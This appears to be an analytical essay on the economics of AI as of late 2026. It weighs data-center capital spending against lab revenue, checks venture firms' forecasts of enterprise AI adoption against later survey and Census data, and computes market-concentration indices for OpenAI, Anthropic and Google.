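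Anthropic's final profit is much smaller because it also has to pay its staff and other bills. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent, down from 19 percent the previous quarter. That measure excludes employees' stock and a large charitable program. Landymore reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, more than three months of sales at its current run-rate. Investors are covering costs that customers would have to cover in Cahn's calculation.

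Cahn expects his formula to become less accurate. Google and others use non-Nvidia chips, and the price of memory has risen sharply, so Nvidia's share of a data center's cost should fall. If its chips made up 40 percent of the cost instead of half, the July 2026 total would be almost $1.9 trillion. The method based on capital spending avoids this error because it includes whatever the companies buy.

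That method has the opposite fault of including computers that no customer pays for directly. Meta, for example, earns nearly all its money from advertising. If better AI leads more people to click on advertisements, Meta's revenue rises without any company selling more AI. Leaving out Meta's $145 billion reduces the four companies' capital spending to $595 billion and the required revenue to $1.19 trillion. Spending on Google's search engine should be subtracted too, but Alphabet does not say how much it spends on search.

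### The railroad comparison

Readers of the 2023 essay objected that buying chips was like building railroads, which might be empty at first but would eventually attract trains and create new destinations. In his 2024 reply, Cahn agreed, but he did not think this would keep the people who had paid for the chips from losing money.

He argued that the owner of a railroad line between San Francisco and Los Angeles can charge a high price because there is room for only so many lines. Almost anyone with enough money can open another data center and rent out chips by the hour, so competition pushes prices down to the cost of running the chips. Chips, unlike track, also lose value as better ones appear. Even with these advantages, many railroad investors lost their money.

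That last point undermines the one about prices, because fewer investors should have lost money if owning track had given them such reliable power over prices. Cahn's argument that chips lose value is more convincing. Railroad track would still be useful if demand came ten years late, but few customers would want ten-year-old chips.

Even so, parts of a data center are long-lived, like a railroad. Suppose a data center costs $100, of which $60 pays for chips and other equipment that last five years and $40 for a building and power lines that last 20. Spread over those lifetimes, the cost is $14 a year, compared with $20 if everything wore out with the chips. The owner can also put new chips in the old building.

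Cahn and his critics both thought AI would spread, but they disagreed about whether investors would profit from it. He expected an oversupply of data centers to lower the price of computing, which would help startups and their customers. The gap he calculated is therefore poor evidence about how many people will use AI. He called revenue a proxy for AI's value to users, but revenue leaves out any value they get beyond what they pay.

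### Four forecasts from June 2024

Cahn expected Nvidia's next chip, the B100, to cause "a final surge in demand." Demand did surge, but it kept growing afterward. The formula implied Nvidia sales of $150 billion a year in June 2024. By the autumn of 2026, Nvidia was selling data center products at nearly three times that rate, and its sales of these products had grown 110 percent in a year. Nvidia had also raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer, so it evidently expected demand to continue.

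He also forecast that newcomers would flood the market, making computing a commodity and driving prices down. Newcomers did arrive, and Nvidia's sales to buyers outside the largest cloud companies rose 195 percent in the year to October 2026, but there was no glut. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought about $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts in the third quarter. In a filing quoted by Nolan, the company says that such computing "currently costs significantly more" than what it buys under multi-year deals. One customer's bills are limited evidence, but a company that spends this much would surely have found cheap computing if it were plentiful.

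It is too early to judge Cahn's forecast of fast depreciation. He thought buyers were overestimating how much an H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2024, would be worth in three to four years, between mid-2027 and mid-2028. He reported that the B100 would perform 2.5 times as well for 25 percent more money. It would therefore do the same work for half the price, and a buyer who could get either chip would pay no more than about half the original price for an H100. When computing is scarce, however, buyers may have to take what they can get, and old chips hold their value longer. Testing the forecast properly would require resale prices or rental rates for H100s.

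Cahn wrote that if he was right, the harm would fall "primarily" on investors. There has been no general collapse to test this, but on October 30, 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion of market value, partly because of worries about capital spending. Of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, all but Microsoft had spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in.

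Increased borrowing makes this forecast less safe than it was in 2024. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that heavy borrowing by technology companies could make loans more expensive for other businesses, and that a downturn among technology companies could spread through the economy. Dubach put AI-related debt at roughly $1.5 trillion and listed lenders, workers and governments among those who might bear losses. Millions of Americans also own these companies' shares through index funds, whether or not they chose to invest in AI.

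### Coding and the next bill

Cahn was more hopeful about revenue in his July 2026 update. He wrote that AI coding had created "a more clear path" to earning back the cost of data centers, and he was impressed by Anthropic's rumored run-rate of $60 billion. He also thought that agents able to work on long tasks had led companies to speed up their spending. Someone who appears to be a reader commented below the post that the industry needs another advance like Claude Code or o1 to justify the numbers. The arithmetic supports the comment, since even the wider estimate of current sales covers only a third of the sales that all four years' chips would require over a five-year life.

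Revenue has nevertheless come to cover a larger share of Cahn's total. In September 2023, OpenAI's $1 billion was 0.5 percent of it. In late 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined $131 billion was 7.6 percent of the $1.72 trillion that his formula then gave. The "hole" is about eight times as large in dollars as in 2023, even though the share covered has risen fifteenfold.

That improvement may be slowing. According to Forlini, OpenAI's run-rate at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's plans. OpenAI said, however, that its sales to businesses had doubled in the third quarter. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144 to 47 percent, and price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million.

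Cloud companies are still growing fast. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) reports that revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose 48 percent in a year to $33.17 billion, and that the company had $677 billion of contracted business still to deliver. Cloud revenue at Google's parent company grew 82 percent earlier in the year, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry* (2026). But the question Cahn asked in 2023, "Who is the customer's customer?", still applies, because the cloud companies' customers include AI companies that have yet to earn the money they have promised to spend.

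EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure, and expected $451.6 billion of that to fall due by the end of 2030. Those payments would average about $108 billion a year, a third more than the company's run-rate revenue in October 2026.

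## How fast businesses adopted, and from whom they bought, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 Menlo Ventures, a venture firm that had invested in Anthropic, published *2023* (Tully, Ionita and Xiao, 2023), the first of its annual reports on AI in business. The report, which included a survey of more than 450 executives in the United States and Europe, estimated that businesses would spend $2.5 billion on generative AI that year, compared with $400 billion on cloud software. It called the $2.5 billion "surprisingly small" and made three predictions.

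Menlo expected businesses to adopt generative AI slowly, as they had adopted cloud computing, which took a decade to reach 30 percent of their software spending. It expected incumbents that added AI to their existing products to stay ahead of startups for "the next few years," until agents and multi-step reasoning became common. It also thought businesses would buy in earnest only when products drew on a company's own data and took over every step of a job instead of just one.

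### A spending series with three definitions

Menlo's later reports allow a test of the first prediction, but the firm has changed what it counts. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025*, put spending at $1.7 billion in 2023, $11.5 billion in 2024 and $37 billion in 2025. The 2023 figure was originally $2.5 billion. According to a footnote, it is lower now because the newer figures leave out inference, the work of running a trained model to answer requests. They still include fees to model companies such as OpenAI, but not what businesses paid cloud providers and specialist hosts to run models for them.

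Spending grew 22-fold in two years when both years are measured by the same definition, but comparing $37 billion with the original $2.5 billion gives growth of about 15-fold.

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) narrowed the definition again by leaving out the cost of training models. That explains why the estimate for 2025 fell from $37 billion to $33 billion, since Menlo had put that year's training costs at $4 billion. The 2023 estimate did not change, so either businesses had spent almost nothing on training that year or Menlo kept the old number.

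| Menlo report | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | September 2026, annualized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2.5 billion | | | |
| 2025 | $1.7 billion | $11.5 billion | $37 billion | |
| 2026 | $1.7 billion | $8.5 billion | $33 billion | $176.8 billion |

The last figure is a run rate, as THE Journal's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026) points out, so businesses had not actually spent that much. If the yearly rate rose by the same percentage each month, from $33 billion to $176.8 billion over twelve months, businesses spent about $86 billion in that time.

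Some figures in the 2025 report are also inconsistent. Menlo put 2024 spending on infrastructure, which it unusually defines to include sales of models, at $9.2 billion. Subtracting that from the 2024 total of $11.5 billion leaves $2.3 billion for applications, but working backward from Menlo's growth rates for each type of application gives about $4.6 billion. Application spending therefore grew eightfold in 2025 if the first figure is right, or fourfold if the second is.

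It is also unclear which countries the totals cover. Dubach treats the $37 billion as American spending, and Menlo surveyed only Americans that year, but Menlo compared the result with the global software market. Dubach puts the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $20 billion and $9 billion at the end of 2025, which combined is less than $37 billion, although he says it was more. Their combined revenue exceeds Menlo's total only in the early 2026 figures, $25 billion and $19 billion, and OpenAI's revenue includes sales to consumers as well as businesses.

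### Slow like the cloud, until 2026

Menlo had measured cloud adoption by the cloud's share of software spending. If that share had risen evenly to 30 percent over ten years, it would have been 9 percent after three. In late 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared, Menlo estimated that AI applications made up just over 6 percent of the software market. By that comparison, the prediction of slow adoption still looked reasonable, although the cloud's actual share after three years was probably below 9 percent, because new technologies tend to start slowly.

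Spending then jumped, and by September 2026 businesses were buying AI applications at a rate of $77.3 billion a year. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026), an investor's summary of Menlo's findings, puts the application software market at more than $600 billion, which would make AI's share about 13 percent. Cloud's share would have been 11 or 12 percent by then if it had risen evenly. The jump in AI's share was probably larger than the rise from 6 to 13 percent suggests, because Menlo's 6 percent for 2025 implies a software market of only about $300 billion. Measured against $600 billion, the 2025 share was about 3 percent.

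SaaStr also reports that AI spending had reached about 30 percent of public cloud revenue. The cloud's similar percentage after ten years was measured against all business software, so the two figures don't show that AI matched the cloud's record in under four years.

Most of the increase in spending came from businesses that were already paying for AI. According to THE Journal, the share of enterprises paying for AI rose from 55 to 65 percent, and that alone would have raised spending by less than a fifth. Average spending rose to 4.7 times the previous year's level but median spending only to 2.2 times, so a small group of heavy spenders pulled up the total.

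Andreessen Horowitz's surveys of large companies show that executives' budgets can be unreliable forecasts. *16 Changes to the Way Enterprises Are Building and Buying Generative AI* (Wang and Xu, 2024) reported that companies had spent an average of $7 million on models in 2023 and that nearly all planned to spend two to five times as much in 2024. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) found that average spending had risen from about $4.5 million to about $7 million over two years.

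The 2026 survey shows growth of 56 percent in two years, far below the plans of early 2024. This is a better measure than comparing the two surveys, which shows no growth since 2023, because they probably drew on different companies. Companies had expected to spend $3.9 million on applications but spent nearly $6 million.

### Who counts as a startup

Menlo's second prediction seems to have failed. Startups' share of application revenue rose from 36 percent in 2024 to 63 percent in 2025, according to Tully and colleagues, so the incumbents lost their lead within about two years.

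It also ended too early for agents to be the cause, as Menlo had expected them to be. Menlo's 2025 survey classed only 16 percent of large companies' AI systems, and 27 percent of startups', as true agents, which plan, act, look at the result and adjust. Most of the rest followed a fixed sequence of steps around a single request to a model.

Much of the startups' lead depends on whether OpenAI and Anthropic count as startups. The 2025 report never defines the word, but its figures imply that they do. Startups' 63 percent share of the $19 billion application market is about $12 billion. General assistants such as ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude for Work and Microsoft Copilot brought in $7.2 billion, which leaves about $12 billion for all other applications. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, startups would have needed practically all of that remainder to reach 63 percent. But incumbents held 29 percent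 of the market for product and engineering tools, and Microsoft's Nuance led in software that writes doctors' notes.

In its 2026 figures, Menlo Ventures counted the AI labs as "AI-native," its term for companies founded around AI. It classed 96 percent of spending on coding tools as AI-native, and the labs' own coding agents accounted for $24 billion of that $34 billion market, so the share could not have reached 96 percent without them.

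A founder with ten employees learns little about her chances from OpenAI's sales, so it helps to count OpenAI and Anthropic separately from other startups. If the two companies received half of the money spent on general assistants in 2025, they would have had 19 percent of application revenue. Other startups would have had 44 percent, still narrowly ahead of incumbents at 37 percent.

Menlo also left out AI features that companies build into existing software, such as the assistant in Intuit's accounting products. If an accounting company adds an assistant and raises its price by 5 percent, Menlo's total may not change. But Menlo's 2023 prediction was specifically about incumbents "who embed AI into existing products," so Menlo was testing it with a measure that excluded much of what it had expected to succeed. Incumbents trailed startups by about $5 billion in 2025, and counting the embedded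 features would have closed that gap if they were worth that much to customers.

### Microsoft's customers and startups' dollars

In January 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that Microsoft clearly led in AI applications at large companies, with Microsoft 365 Copilot first in workplace chat and GitHub Copilot first in coding. They surveyed 100 companies, 88 of which had more than $1 billion in yearly revenue. When an incumbent offered a suitable product, 65 percent preferred it because they trusted the seller, it worked with their existing systems and it was simpler to buy.

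Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate Microsoft's lead. But its choice of companies favored Microsoft, because a corporation with 10,000 employees probably has a Microsoft contract already, while a software firm with 30 can try a new coding tool right away. The survey company also picked respondents from its own database instead of at random, and required them to be using AI already.

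A product can also have the most customers without having the most revenue. Suppose 70 large companies each pay an incumbent $100,000 for a coding assistant, and 20 each pay a startup $600,000 for agents. The startup has 50 fewer customers but earns $12 million to the incumbent's $7 million.

Something similar seems to have happened in coding. If incumbents had the same 29 percent share of coding in 2025 as they had of product and engineering tools, they earned about $1.2 billion from it. Their 4 percent share of a much larger market in September 2026 would be worth about $1.4 billion a year. GitHub Copilot could have kept nearly all its customers while its share fell sharply.

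Wang and colleagues say they excluded AI coding startups, but this matters less to the dispute than it appears to. They mention the exclusion when discussing purchases of models, so they most likely left out companies such as Cursor as buyers of Anthropic's models, and large companies could still report using Cursor's product. The exclusion would then affect the shares of the model market, where Menlo and Andreessen Horowitz had each invested in the company that its own survey ranked first.

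Stated preferences may not last, either. In an earlier Andreessen Horowitz survey, developers' satisfaction score for Microsoft's Copilot fell 48 points after they tried Cursor. Some of the 65 percent may not have used anything else.

Access records support the view that incumbents have many users. Okta, which sells software for logging in to workplace applications, examined records from more than 20,000 organizations between June 2022 and June 2026. It found that AI startups were growing fast but that incumbents with added AI features still held most of the market. Okta has its own customers to please, but it has less at stake in this question than a venture firm does. Its records show which products people open but not how much anyone pays for them.

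Purchasing records are closer to Menlo's measure. The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software* reports that AI providers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Sierra accounted for 8 percent of spending by customers of Zip, which sells purchasing software.

### Coding pulls away

Menlo's categories grew at very different rates. The 2026 figures in the table are annualized, and the healthcare figure excludes the labs' own products.

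| Application | 2024 | 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | $550 million | $4.0 billion | $34.0 billion |
| Chatbots and other general tools | About $1.6 billion | $8.4 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Healthcare | $450 million | $1.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Customer service | | $630 million | $2.7 billion |
| IT | | $700 million | $1.6 billion |
| Marketing | | $660 million | $1.2 billion |

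Coding spending grew sevenfold in 2025 and, by Menlo's latest figure, 7.7-fold in 2026 (Rojas 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*). The latest figure implies that Menlo had quietly raised its 2025 estimate to about $4.4 billion. a16z's *Where enterprises are actually adopting AI* also ranks coding among the leading uses by revenue, along with customer support and search.

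Menlo credited the startup Cursor with beating GitHub Copilot in 2025. Cursor's editor could take a whole codebase into account and change several files at once before Copilot could. It also let programmers use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 as soon as it came out, while GitHub's choice of models depended on Microsoft's partnerships. Individual programmers adopted Cursor and then persuaded their employers to pay for it. The company reached $200 million in revenue before it hired anyone to sell to large businesses.

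A year later, the companies that supplied Cursor's models had taken most of the market. Sales of the labs' coding agents grew from about $1 billion to $24 billion, while sales of everyone else's coding products grew 2.9 times to $10 billion. Subtracting the incumbents' 4 percent of the market leaves about $8.7 billion for independent startups. Their sales had more than doubled, but their share had fallen by more than half, to a quarter of the market.

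Incumbents did better in fields where they already ran the systems people worked in. By September 2026 they had 91 percent of AI spending in IT and 68 percent in human resources. According to SaaStr, they had also held or gained share in nearly half of Menlo's categories. But the IT and human resources markets are small, and businesses spent only about $2 billion on incumbents' AI products in the two combined, one seventeenth of what they spent on coding tools.

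The growth of coding supports Menlo's third prediction, because a tool that reads a company's codebase and edits many files is a good example of a product built into a workflow. Software that writes doctors' notes is another, and American health systems spent $600 million on it in 2025. Doctors spend about one hour on documentation for every five hours of care, and Menlo reported that this software cut documentation time by more than half. Marketing and law led the specialized uses in 2023, and Menlo correctly expected healthcare to follow.

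But the largest category in 2025 was general assistants, not specialized products. Businesses spent $7.2 billion on assistants before most of these products fitted any particular workflow. Menlo's prediction matches the products that grew fastest in 2026 better than those that spread first. It was also vague enough that almost any successful product could count as offering a better workflow.

Menlo was less successful in recommending the developer tools of the "modern AI stack" as an attractive field for startups. It had invested in the vector database company Pinecone. Two years later businesses spent $1.5 billion on such tools, less than a tenth of what they spent on applications, and Menlo said established companies such as Databricks and MongoDB had benefited most.

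### Building and buying

Wang and Xu found in early 2024 that large companies were "building, not buying, apps—for now." Few finished products were good enough, and paying a model company for access had made it much easier to build a support chatbot in-house. Wang and Xu expected this to hurt startups that put a simple interface on someone else's model.

The caution in "for now" was justified. Menlo reported that companies had bought 53 percent of their AI products in 2024 and 76 percent in 2025, and Wang and colleagues found a continued shift toward outside products in January 2026. Menlo had already reported in 2023 that 80 percent of respondents bought generative AI software, but that figure included any company that had bought a single tool, even if it had built nine others itself.

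Coding agents may now be reversing the trend for ordinary software. In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 32 percent of respondents' organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). This is compatible with Menlo's 76 percent, since a company that buys 30 products and builds one would count toward both.

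So far the damage to software companies appears small. According to SaaStr, 55 percent of the new money for AI came from new budgets and 22 percent from software budgets. Incumbents kept more than half of that 22 percent by converting their own customers to AI products. Startups and labs got the rest, $12.6 billion, or about 2 percent of the application software market. Newcomers gained on incumbents at close to that yearly pace in Lauten and George's study of the cloud. The estimates rest on what executives said about where the money came from, and a manager whose budget has just grown may not know what the company cut to pay for it.

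### What the government counted

The U.S. Census Bureau, which unlike venture capital firms has no startups to promote, surveys a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks. Most of these businesses are much smaller than the companies investors write about. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. A July working paper from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, as described by TechInformed, put the share at just over 21 percent in the second quarter.

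Until November 2025, the Census Bureau's survey asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services." The new question covers "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used ChatGPT only to write job advertisements could have answered no in October and yes in December. Dror Poleg, who charts the series, therefore marks a break between the two wordings and warns against reading the jump as growth in adoption.

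Investors' surveys cannot supply a comparable adoption rate. All respondents to Menlo's 2025 survey and Andreessen Horowitz's 2026 survey worked at companies that were actively using AI, so the surveys can show what adopters buy but not what share of businesses have adopted AI.

Company size explains part of the remaining difference. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes responses to a special set of Census questions about who uses AI and for what. According to its abstract, 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. The second figure counts everyone employed by a firm that uses AI, so if a company with 900 workers uses it in one office of 20, all 900 are counted.

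Household surveys can count AI use at work that business surveys miss. The Federal Reserve note compares the business survey with the Real-Time Population Survey, a survey of individuals. If ten employees use personal ChatGPT accounts without telling anyone, their manager may truthfully tell the Census Bureau that the business does not use AI, while all ten report using it in a household survey. Citing research by Aaron Chatterji and other economists, Menlo estimates that about 27 percent of use on personal accounts such as ChatGPT Plus is for work. It calculated that tools that spread through individual users, including those personal accounts, might make up close to 40 percent of application spending.

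Businesses at first overestimated how quickly they would adopt AI. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share of businesses using AI to grow by more than 25 percent in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. By late 2025 their forecasts were accurate. The Bureau of Economic Analysis also found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

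### Growth at several speeds

McKinsey's respondents reported much wider use than the Census Bureau's. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), nearly nine in ten said their organizations regularly used AI in at least one business function, but only 44 percent said they were scaling it across the whole organization, up from 38 percent a year earlier. Matt Turck's 2024 estimate that large companies would need three to five years to deploy generative AI is consistent with the evidence so far, since most companies had not finished by the end of 2025. Among organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent were scaling agents, up from 27 percent, while the share among smaller organizations stayed at 22 percent.

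| Measure | Earlier | Later | Growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on AI, annualized | $33 billion (2025) | $176.8 billion (September 2026) | 5.4 times | Menlo Ventures |
| Average company's AI spending | 2025 | 2026 | 4.7 times | THE Journal |
| Median company's AI spending | 2025 | 2026 | 2.2 times | THE Journal |
| Enterprises paying for AI | 55% | 65% | 1.2 times | THE Journal |
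| Organizations scaling AI throughout | 38% (2025) | 44% (2026) | 1.2 times | McKinsey |

A single company's adoption can grow at all of these speeds at once, depending on the measure. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 employees use a chatbot at $30 a month each, for $36,000 a year. The next year 120 employees use it, and 20 of them, all programmers, also run agents at $500 a month each. The company now spends $163,200 a year, about 4.5 times as much as before, but has only 20% more users. A survey that counts businesses would record one adopter in both years.

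Agents make spending depend less on how many people use AI, because they keep working when nobody is typing. On OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models, agents accounted for 80 percent of the text that models processed in 2026. Agent use had grown 37-fold since overtaking direct human use in February, compared with fivefold growth in human use. Menlo has invested in OpenRouter, and the developers who use the service are hardly typical of businesses, but the growth in agent use is consistent with the jump in coding bills.

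None of this measures productivity. If an agent needs ten tries at $2 each to finish a task, the customer pays $20, but the finished work is worth no more than if the agent had succeeded on the first try for $2. Menlo's calculation that every dollar spent on developing models brought in $1.70 of revenue is about the companies that sell AI and doesn't measure what their customers gained.

The surveys contain only modest evidence on those gains. Software teams told Menlo in 2025 that they worked at least 15 percent faster with AI, a useful gain but much smaller than the sevenfold rise in coding spending that year. Wang and colleagues found that companies reported positive returns, but smaller ones than social media discussion would suggest. They thought this was because companies were still learning to use the technology and many were using less capable products from incumbents. Their firm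 invests in the incumbents' competitors, so this explanation suits its interests, and the survey did not test it.

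## How concentrated the market had become by late 2026

Menlo Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz disagreed about which company earned the most from selling businesses access to AI models. In December 2025, Tully and colleagues at Menlo, which had invested in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40 percent of business spending on this access and OpenAI 27 percent. Seven weeks later, Wang and colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in OpenAI, estimated that OpenAI received about 56 percent of large companies' spending on models.

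The two firms agreed that a few companies dominated. Wang and colleagues described an "emerging oligopoly." Three years earlier, their firm had published an essay forecasting "many, many players" at every level of the market.

### Two surveys of different buyers

Menlo surveyed 495 AI decision-makers at American companies. It asked how much of their AI work ran on each model and gave more weight to larger applications, including those built by startups. It also checked the answers against published company finances where it could. Its spending shares are therefore estimates based mainly on usage. Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 executives in several countries, all at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. It left out AI coding startups, which probably included some of Anthropic's biggest customers.

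Both estimates can be right if large companies account for a small enough share of spending. For example, OpenAI's overall share would be 27 percent if it had 56 percent of large companies' spending and 15 percent of everyone else's, and large companies made up 29 percent of the market. For both estimates to hold, large companies could make up at most 48 percent of the market, and only if nobody else bought anything from OpenAI.

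That would be surprising in most software markets, and Wang and colleagues wrote that large enterprises hold the majority of IT budgets. But spending on models is unusually concentrated. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, used payment records from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, and found that 1 percent of businesses accounted for 80 percent of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. These were mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of businesses either, but the pattern makes it plausible that the Andreessen Horowitz survey missed many of the heaviest buyers.

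Andreessen Horowitz disclosed its stake in OpenAI near the top of its article. Menlo put an asterisk beside Anthropic's name and explained it at the end of the main text. Wang and colleagues also reported that Anthropic was gaining faster than any other leading lab and that executives expected OpenAI's share to keep falling, both unfavorable findings for an OpenAI investor. The samples differ enough to explain the disagreement even if neither firm adjusted its results, though a stake could still influence which buyers a firm surveys.

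### The concentration index

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split evenly among four companies scores 2,500. Squaring gives large companies much more weight than small ones. Under the American merger guidelines issued in 2023, a market that scores above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

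The table applies this to estimates of the business market for model access by Tully and colleagues and, for 2026, by Menlo Ventures.

| | 2023 | 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% | 31% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% | 55% |
| Google | 7% | 21% | 9% |
| Combined share | 69% | 88% | 95% |
| The three companies' part of the index | 2,693 | 2,770 | 4,067 |

Between 2023 and 2025 the three companies' combined share rose by 19 percentage points, but their contribution to the index barely changed. OpenAI alone contributed 2,500 points in 2023. By 2025 Anthropic led with a smaller share than OpenAI had held, and the three companies were closer in size. Three equal companies with a combined 88 percent would have contributed 2,581 points, slightly less than the actual figure.

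Once the other companies are counted, the index may have fallen between 2023 and 2025, even though the three leaders took a larger share of the money. In 2023 the others had 31 percent, which would have added 192 points if five companies had shared it equally, or 480 if two had. In 2025 Meta's Llama, Cohere, Mistral and many smaller suppliers had the remaining 12 percent, which could add at most 144 points.

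The 2026 index is easier to complete because a breakdown of open models, which received 4 percent of spending, is available. According to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese account of Menlo's findings, Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 61 percent of that spending, followed by DeepSeek with 15 percent, GLM with 11 percent and Llama with 7 percent. These four models add only about 7 points to the index, for a total of roughly 4,074, which is about the score of a market divided equally between two and a half companies.

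Menlo's shares are less precise than the index makes them look, so the 2023 index is a rough starting point. In July 2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) gave OpenAI a 50 percent share for 2023 and said its shares measured usage, not spending. In December, the same 50 percent appeared in a series that Menlo described as approximate dollars. Usage and spending can differ widely. In 2026, open models had 19 percent of usage but only 4 percent of spending.

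Menlo also published the 2026 estimate 16 days before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, when a flattering number would have especially helped Anthropic's investors. Campus Technology's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth* (2026) notes that the report mixes survey answers with modeled estimates. But the finding of high concentration depends little on which company leads. If Menlo had credited Anthropic with ten points of market share that belonged to OpenAI, the three companies would still contribute 3,787 to the index.

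### Other counts, other leaders

Surveys that count customers rank the companies differently from estimates of spending.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies using its models in production, January 2026 | 44% | 78% | | Wang and colleagues |
| Main platform for building agents, August 2026 | 11% | 33% | 24% | Marshall |
| Businesses paying the company, October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | | Kharazian |
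| Spending on model access, September 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | Menlo Ventures |

The figures on agents come from 162 companies that named a main platform in a survey by the news site VentureBeat. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, found that 38 percent of the companies using Anthropic's platform made it their main one, compared with 69 percent for OpenAI's. If the shares in the table measured sales, the three companies would contribute 1,786 to the index, less than half of Menlo's figure.

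Google's position varies most. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) ranked Google first, with 68 percent of organizations using it in production, compared with 41 percent for OpenAI. But the survey counted anyone using "Google Cloud or Gemini," so the Google figure could include companies that only ran another developer's model on Google's cloud. Google may also have many light users, while Anthropic may have fewer customers who each use it more heavily by running coding agents all day.

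### Startup revenue

In May 2026, Efrati and Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* that 34 leading AI startups tracked by The Information had combined annualized revenue of nearly $80 billion, up 112 percent in six months. Anthropic and OpenAI took about 89 percent of it, and Anthropic alone accounted for about half, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*. Squaring and adding the two companies' shares, 50 percent for Anthropic and 39 percent for OpenAI, gives a concentration score of 4,021, close to Menlo's result for a different market. The Information's totals include sales to consumers as well as businesses.

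Hwang, a reporter for the South Korean outlet DigitalToday, notes that the 89 percent figure covers startups that sell models or applications but excludes both startups that rent out Nvidia chips and listed companies such as Google and Microsoft. Counting the excluded companies' AI sales would lower the two labs' share. Dubach similarly argues that estimates of business AI revenue differ because they include different things in the total, not because they count them differently.

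Payments between companies distort the figure in both directions. Anthropic shares some revenue with Amazon and Google, and OpenAI owes Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue through 2030, so both labs keep less than they report. But application startups pay part of their revenue to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the database counts that money twice. If the other 32 startups paid the two labs half of their $8.8 billion, removing the duplicate would raise the labs' share to 94 percent.

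The other 32 startups' annualized revenue grew by half in six months, from about $5.8 billion, even though their share fell from 15.5 to 11 percent. Three of them, Perplexity, ElevenLabs and Cognition, passed $500 million in that time.

### Venture funding and Anthropic's listing

Investors' money had become concentrated too. SaaStr's *Top 10 Learnings from Sapphire Ventures 2026 Software x AI Report* says that the 20 largest deals took 41 percent of venture funding for business software in 2025, up from an average of about 8 percent between 2015 and 2022, and that the top five alone took 30 percent. Of the 15 largest deals from 2023 to 2025, ten went to AI labs.

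International Business Times' *Enterprise AI Investment Puts Greater Focus on Practical AI Value* (2026) cites an estimate by the accounting firm EY that AI companies raised about $430 billion of venture capital in the first half of 2026, up from $254 billion in all of 2025. Funding is weaker evidence of market power than sales are, since a lab may raise a lot of money because its sales do not yet cover its costs.

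A market map can make a concentrated market look fragmented. In Next Big Teng's *Sustained competition or inevitable concentration*, an investor at Bessemer called the number of logos on her firm's map of AI infrastructure "shocking." Some executives she met were so tired of choosing among suppliers that they thought about waiting for the market to consolidate. A few of the companies on the map were raising most of the money.

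*Clash of the Titans* (Hernandez, 2026), a PitchBook report on business software, excluded deals by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic from its funding charts. That made the trend among ordinary software startups easier to see but removed the most concentrated part of the market. Hernandez argued that models were becoming commodities and that lasting value would come from companies' own data and from software that handles entire workflows, but spending figures for the rest of 2026 showed the opposite trend.

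Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That was about four fifths of what business software companies raised in 2025's 14 venture rounds of $1 billion or more. By the end of the first day, investors valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, about 22 times its October run-rate revenue.

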